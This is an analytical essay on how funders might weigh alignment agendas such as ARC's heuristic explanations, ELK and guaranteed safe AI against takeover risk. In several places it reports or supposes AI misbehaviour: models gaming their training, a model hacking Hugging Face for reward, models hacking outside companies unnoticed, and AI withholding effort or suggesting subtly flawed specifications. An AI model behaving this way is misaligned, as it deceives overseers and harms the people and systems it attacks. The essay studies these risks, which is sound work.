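Christiano sorts most current alignment research into three kinds. Some researchers try to influence how a model generalises from its training. Others build monitoring and controls to make a takeover attempt fail, or change training so that it doesn't reward such attempts. A third group tries to detect misalignment by testing models or examining their internals.

He expects failures within each kind to be highly correlated. Capable models might end up training-gaming (doing whatever training is most likely to reinforce) however developers adjust the details, and all the work on generalisation would then fail at once. Monitoring stops working when people can't recognise a malicious action even after someone points it out, and many monitoring schemes could reach that point at the same time. Detection would still reveal a problem, but developers would have to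 fix it with the other two kinds of method or slow down.

A simple calculation shows how much correlation matters. Suppose each kind has a 25 per cent chance of failing. If the failures were independent, all three would fail with probability

0.25³ ≈ 1.6 per cent.

If they always failed together, the chance of total failure would be 25 per cent, and a fourth method that failed along with them would not reduce it. An independent method with only a 10 per cent chance of working would reduce it to 22.5 per cent.

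Christiano thinks ARC's method is independent in this sense. Other researchers optimise a model's performance on training data and adjust the training so that good behaviour carries over. ARC wants to estimate how the model would behave in situations that developers can't create in the lab, then train it to lower the estimated danger. Christiano expects the method to work even if reinforcement learning always produces training-gaming.

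Existing methods might still give researchers time to look for something better. Christiano expects them to gain months or years, and thinks a delay of four years is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger. He imagines a chaotic period in which immediate threats take up most people's attention. AI would speed up research, but people might not understand its solutions to unfamiliar problems quickly enough to rely on them.

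He also doubts that waiting would teach researchers much. He thinks his 2016 description of powerful AI fits the AI of 2026 well, and he expects smaller changes between now and superhuman AI. In his view, a model that hacks the AI company Hugging Face to earn a reward needs only more ability, not a new kind of motive, to try to take over a government.

### What a cut from 20 to 19.6 per cent implies

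Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about 2 per cent of its current size, for example from 20 to 19.6 per cent. Let p be ARC's chance of success, m the fraction of that chance that depends on doing the work now, and c the fraction of the risk that success would remove. The relative reduction is

p × m × c.

With p = 0.1, a reduction of 0.02 requires m × c = 0.2, where m is the difference made by working now and c is the share of the risk that success removes. For example, m would be 0.4 if starting later lowered ARC's chance of success from 10 to 6 per cent, and c would be 0.5 if success halved the risk. Christiano doesn't give m and c separately. His total also includes some smaller benefits, so the product he has in mind may be a little below 0.2.

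The table gives the remaining risk, starting from 20 per cent, for different values of p and m × c.

| ARC's chance of success (p) | m × c = 0.2 | m × c = 0.1 | m × c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 19.60 | 19.80 | 19.90 |
| 5 per cent | 19.80 | 19.90 | 19.95 |
| 1 per cent | 19.96 | 19.98 | 19.99 |

If the chance of success is 1 per cent, the benefit is a tenth of Christiano's estimate. No values of m and c could raise it to his figure, because even if success removed all the risk and nobody would otherwise have done the work, the risk would fall only to 19.8 per cent.

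Published results do little to settle whether 1 or 10 per cent is closer to the truth. ARC's methods have beaten sampling on some random networks, but the largest trained network it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. Christiano is an informed judge, but people tend to lead projects whose chances they rate more highly than others do.

Whether a small chance justifies the spending also depends on how few people are involved. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full time on technical AI safety, twice as many as in 2022. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* puts the number working on ARC's kind of research at between 1 and 10. If 10 people could reduce the risk by 2 per cent, 60 equally productive groups of that size would reduce it by

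1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70 per cent.

On Christiano's figures, ARC's researchers achieve more per person than the field's average unless the whole field removes at least 70 per cent of the risk. If ARC's chance is 1 per cent, the threshold falls to about 11 per cent.

This comparison favours ARC, because Christiano's estimate covers several years and he expects ARC to grow rapidly. With 30 people, the thresholds would be about 33 and 4 per cent. The comparison also uses averages, but a funder needs to know what the next researcher would add. If ARC's chance of success is near 10 per cent, it looks like an exceptional use of people, but at 1 per cent it could easily be worse than the alternatives.

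### A breakdown need not involve alien concepts

The breakdowns Christiano describes could happen even if AI systems shared every human concept. A model that games its training might have exactly its developers' concept of honesty but act only to get rewarded. A plan could be too long for people to check even if they understood every word.

Protection against alien concepts is worth less if most breakdowns have other causes. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the chance of a breakdown is 25 per cent and that alien concepts would cause one breakdown in five. A method that helped only with alien concepts would then insure against a 5 per cent risk. Wentworth, who gives Yudkowsky a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being basically right about concepts, might attribute a larger share of breakdowns to them. Dalrymple, who now thinks language models have learned what it means to be good, would presumably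 put the share lower.

If AI systems turned out to share human concepts, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) would lose the most value of the three agendas, because the translation it looks for would probably be short and simpler methods might find it. Heuristic explanations and guaranteed safe AI would still be useful against a model that understood people perfectly and deceived them, the first for estimating how often the model would cause a catastrophe and the second for restricting it with a proof checker. Funders who doubt that concepts will diverge can therefore have good reason to support these two agendas, mainly for protection against deception, with protection against alien concepts as an additional benefit.

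### Reasons to spend the money elsewhere

In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says one of the main arguments against a project like his own is that developers of today's AI systems are not pushing existing methods to their limits, and could greatly reduce the chance of a takeover by applying them much harder. He thinks it fairly likely that these methods could in principle work all the way to superhuman AI, but that a takeover happens anyway because developers implement them badly.

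The value of ARC's work depends on how the risk divides between these two causes. Suppose the total risk of a takeover is 20 per cent and the chance of a breakdown is 25 per cent. If half of all breakdowns ended in a takeover, they would account for 12.5 of the 20 percentage points. If only one in five did, perhaps because researchers found another method or people agreed not to build uncontrollable AI, breakdowns would account for 5 points and poor implementation for the other 15.

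Now suppose that success at ARC would remove 80 per cent of the risk that follows a breakdown and none of the rest. It would remove half of the total risk in the first case and a fifth in the second. With p = 0.1 and m = 0.4, ARC's work would reduce the risk from 20 to 19.6 per cent in the first case and to 19.84 per cent in the second. In the second case, poor implementation would be the larger source of risk, and better monitoring, security and training might do more good than new theory.

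One critic in the discussion thinks Christiano is far too generous to existing methods. The critic argues that most alignment work consists of building training environments loosely associated with good behaviour, and that no technique companies now use has a real chance of scaling. The critic says a recent wave of cybersecurity incidents involved all models at similar rates, although their developers had invested very different amounts in alignment. Developers also took weeks to notice that their models were hacking outside companies. Christiano counts adjustments to training environments among the existing methods, and is more optimistic than the critic that they will help.

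These incidents can support either side. Similar failure rates suggest that current alignment techniques are weak, which strengthens the case for new ones. But leaving models unsupervised for weeks is poor implementation that developers could fix without any advance in theory.

Funders might also wait because later AI systems may do this research better and more cheaply. In 2025, ARIA dropped its plan for a special machine-learning team because Dalrymple expected general-purpose AI to provide many of the same skills soon. According to Ammann, ARIA moved the £18m it had set aside for that team into tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs.

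Geoffrey Irving, who leads a new alignment nonprofit called Resolution, also expects AI to do much of the work, but concludes that theory deserves more money now. In an interview that Reed summarises, Irving argues that theory is dramatically underexplored because AI companies have repeatedly succeeded by tinkering. AI could automate an unusual amount of theoretical work by proposing conjectures, searching for counterexamples and verifying proofs. Irving adds that negative results would be useful too, because a proof that some approach to alignment meets a fundamental obstacle could justify slowing down or ruling out an unsafe way of training. In the calculation above, benefits like this are included only among Christiano's "smaller paths to impact".

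Christiano is hiring someone to lead the automation of ARC's work, though he worries about the quality of AI's conceptual research. This suggests first funding people who can state the problems precisely, and holding back some of the money for large-scale searches until AI makes them cheaper.

A commenter on Christiano's post suggested that ARC's research could speed up AI development. Someone who could find compact explanations of how an AI does something difficult could probably build an AI that did it more efficiently. Guaranteed safe AI has a similar effect, which Dalrymple welcomes. He expects AI companies to use ARIA's tools to train models in formal reasoning, and thinks the improved models will make the tools more valuable. Neither ARC nor ARIA has published an estimate of how much of their work's benefit would be lost to faster AI progress.

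Others asked whether ARC's methods would apply to an AI that keeps learning after its release, or to many AI systems interacting over a long time. An AI whose weights kept changing would presumably need an explanation that changed with them. If future AI works in either of these ways, a method for fixed networks might solve only part of the problem, even if ARC achieves all its current goals.

### Whether the agendas would fail together

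Spreading money over several agendas gives little protection if the same obstacle could stop all of them. ELK, heuristic explanations and mechanistic anomaly detection come close to sharing such an obstacle. ARC's version of anomaly detection needs an explanation of normal behaviour before it can detect abnormal behaviour. Christiano also hopes to use explanations to identify how a model represents things like the diamond in the ELK example, which would achieve much of ELK's purpose.

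Suppose researchers have a 10 per cent chance of finding suitable explanations, and all three agendas need them. However many teams work on the three, the chance that any of them succeeds can't exceed 10 per cent. Adding an independent agenda with its own 10 per cent chance would raise the probability of at least one success to

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 per cent.

Some research on ELK and anomaly detection avoids this bottleneck. EleutherAI's detectors and the probes for quirky models use activations without explaining the whole network, though their performance has varied widely between tasks and models. Other researchers hope to understand networks thoroughly by more traditional means. Christiano considers that work quite similar to ARC's agenda, so it may add little diversity, and he thinks it is significantly less likely to succeed.

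The three agendas also depend heavily on one organisation, ARC. It has already moved from ELK to anomaly detection and explanations, and then away from anomaly detection. With so few people working on these problems, a bad choice of direction at ARC could set back all three agendas. A second group with different leaders would reduce this risk even if it worked on the same mathematics.

Guaranteed safe AI can fail for different reasons than ARC's agenda. It needs sound world models and specifications, which its advocates might write without understanding any neural network. ARC could succeed in explaining networks even if nobody could build a reliable mathematical model of society. So a funder who supports both is better protected against failure than one who puts the same money into two versions of ARC's agenda.

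The protection is incomplete because both approaches need people to define unacceptable outcomes, in a specification or a catastrophe detector. If nobody can define harm well enough, both could miss the same dangers.

These agendas also increasingly depend on help from AI. If existing alignment methods broke down, the AI systems available to finish the work might withhold effort or suggest subtly flawed specifications. Completing the parts that need the most trust before then would reduce this problem, which is another reason not to leave all the work to later AI.

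### Where staff and money go now

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates how many people work full time on different approaches. The researchers spent only about two hours on each entry, so the figures are rough.

| Approach | What the researchers do | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust models by training on their outputs | More than 500 |
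| Safeguards | Block harmful use while a model is running | More than 100 |
| Reasoning monitors | Read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour | 10–100 |
| Control | Get useful work safely from a model that may be hostile | 5–50 |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Require outputs to meet a formal specification | 10–100 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that a safety method works given enough resources | 5–10 |
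| Heuristic explanations | Explain networks in a form that algorithms can use | 1–10 |

Iterative alignment has by far the most staff. According to Arb Research, one of its assumptions is that models learn "a fundamentally humanish ontology". Most of the people counted in the table therefore rely on an assumption that the four agendas were designed not to need.

Based on the estimate of 600 technical researchers, between 0.2 and 1.7 per cent work on heuristic explanations and between 1.7 and 17 per cent on guaranteed safe AI. The true shares may be lower, because Arb Research's minimum figures for iterative alignment and safeguards alone add up to 600. The two surveys evidently counted people differently.

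Money is harder to compare because most large grants cover many kinds of research. ARIA's £59m programme is the clearest commitment to guaranteed safe AI, but since it turned towards cybersecurity, only part of that money still pays for protection against an AI with alien concepts. Ammann reports that the programme's tool development was fully funded by May 2026, with some money left for applications. ARIA expects its open call to fund only a small number of projects.

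The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a broader fund with other governments, companies and charities. AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded more than £27m to over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. The round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, and AISI shortlisted 101. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the British government said in February 2026 that a second round would open, but AISI has since said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

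OpenAI contributed about £5.6m, roughly a fifth of this money. Its *Advancing independent research AI alignment* says that the dominant methods might not scale as expected, and that outside researchers doing "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" would then be especially important. This is close to Christiano's argument, and it comes from a company that relies on the dominant methods. But the projects cover subjects such as complexity theory, economics and game theory, so only some are likely to bear on alien concepts.

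The largest new commitment is a $160m grant that the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving approved for Resolution. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the grant as the funder's largest ever for AI safety. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160M commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to July, a month after Resolution began. Resolution plans a portfolio of theoretical and empirical projects, "all of which could fail", but any one of which would give more confidence in alignment if it succeeded. This makes Resolution a second well-funded place for work on alignment theory, though its purpose is much wider than dealing with alien concepts.

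ARC has received far smaller grants. According to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended $1.25m over two years for ARC in November 2022. Resolution's grant is 128 times as large. ARC may have received much more money since, but the comparison gives an idea of how quickly a funder can now expand this kind of work. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, and that more philanthropic money may soon arrive from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's stock-market listing. The post describes the challenge for other nonprofits as turning additional money into progress.

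People may therefore be scarcer than money. If the number of people working on heuristic explanations rose from 10 to 30, they would make up about 5 per cent of the estimated 600 technical researchers. That share would fit Christiano's view that scientific understanding should be the large majority of alignment work and fundamentally new methods should get only "a bit of effort". It would also be reasonable given a 1 to 10 per cent chance of success, provided that some of the new people worked outside ARC and funders reviewed the results after about a year. For guaranteed safe AI, moving existing money towards world models and specifications would probably protect better against alien concepts than increasing the total budget for verified software.

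### What should raise or lower the share

The most immediate evidence will come from small trained networks. A convincing explanation of ARC's 432-weight network, followed by competitive estimates for larger ones, would make a 10 per cent chance of success more plausible and justify more staff. One commenter on *Returning to ARC* describes a private tool that calculates this network's accuracy from its weights and matches the result of random sampling to six decimal places. A match that close suggests the tool may have used the same sample, because a random sample's average normally differs slightly from the true average. An estimate made before drawing the sample would be better evidence.

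How well a method scales to larger networks matters as much as its first success. Christiano is prepared to abandon any method that scales less well than training. If a year of work with extensive AI assistance produced no method for explaining even the smallest trained networks, funders should lower ARC's share and look for a different theoretical approach.

The share of funds for these agendas should also depend on evidence about training-gaming. If models from several companies kept gaming their training despite very different data, rewards and designs, existing methods would look more likely to fail together. If an easy change to training reliably prevented this, even as models became more capable, the case for a hedge would weaken.

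Researchers could also test how near monitoring is to its limit. They could give human reviewers a mix of real sabotage and harmless actions, along with advice from an AI that the reviewers had no reason to trust. If skilled reviewers often couldn't tell the two apart even after being shown the important step, methods that don't rely on human judgment of each action would deserve more funding.

Investigating real incidents would help to show whether the methods were weak or poorly implemented. If most incidents happened because a company left out a known precaution, money should go first to applying such precautions. If most happened despite careful use of the best available methods, the share of funds for new methods should rise.

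For ELK, the relevant sign is whether finding human concepts inside models requires increasingly complicated translations. For guaranteed safe AI, the sign is whether anyone can write a useful world model for a setting full of people, and whether independent attackers then fail to find a serious danger it omits. Ammann has left open whether ARIA will hold another call for applications in 2027. A call that included a test of this kind of world model would provide much better evidence about whether to expand the agenda than further success with verified software.
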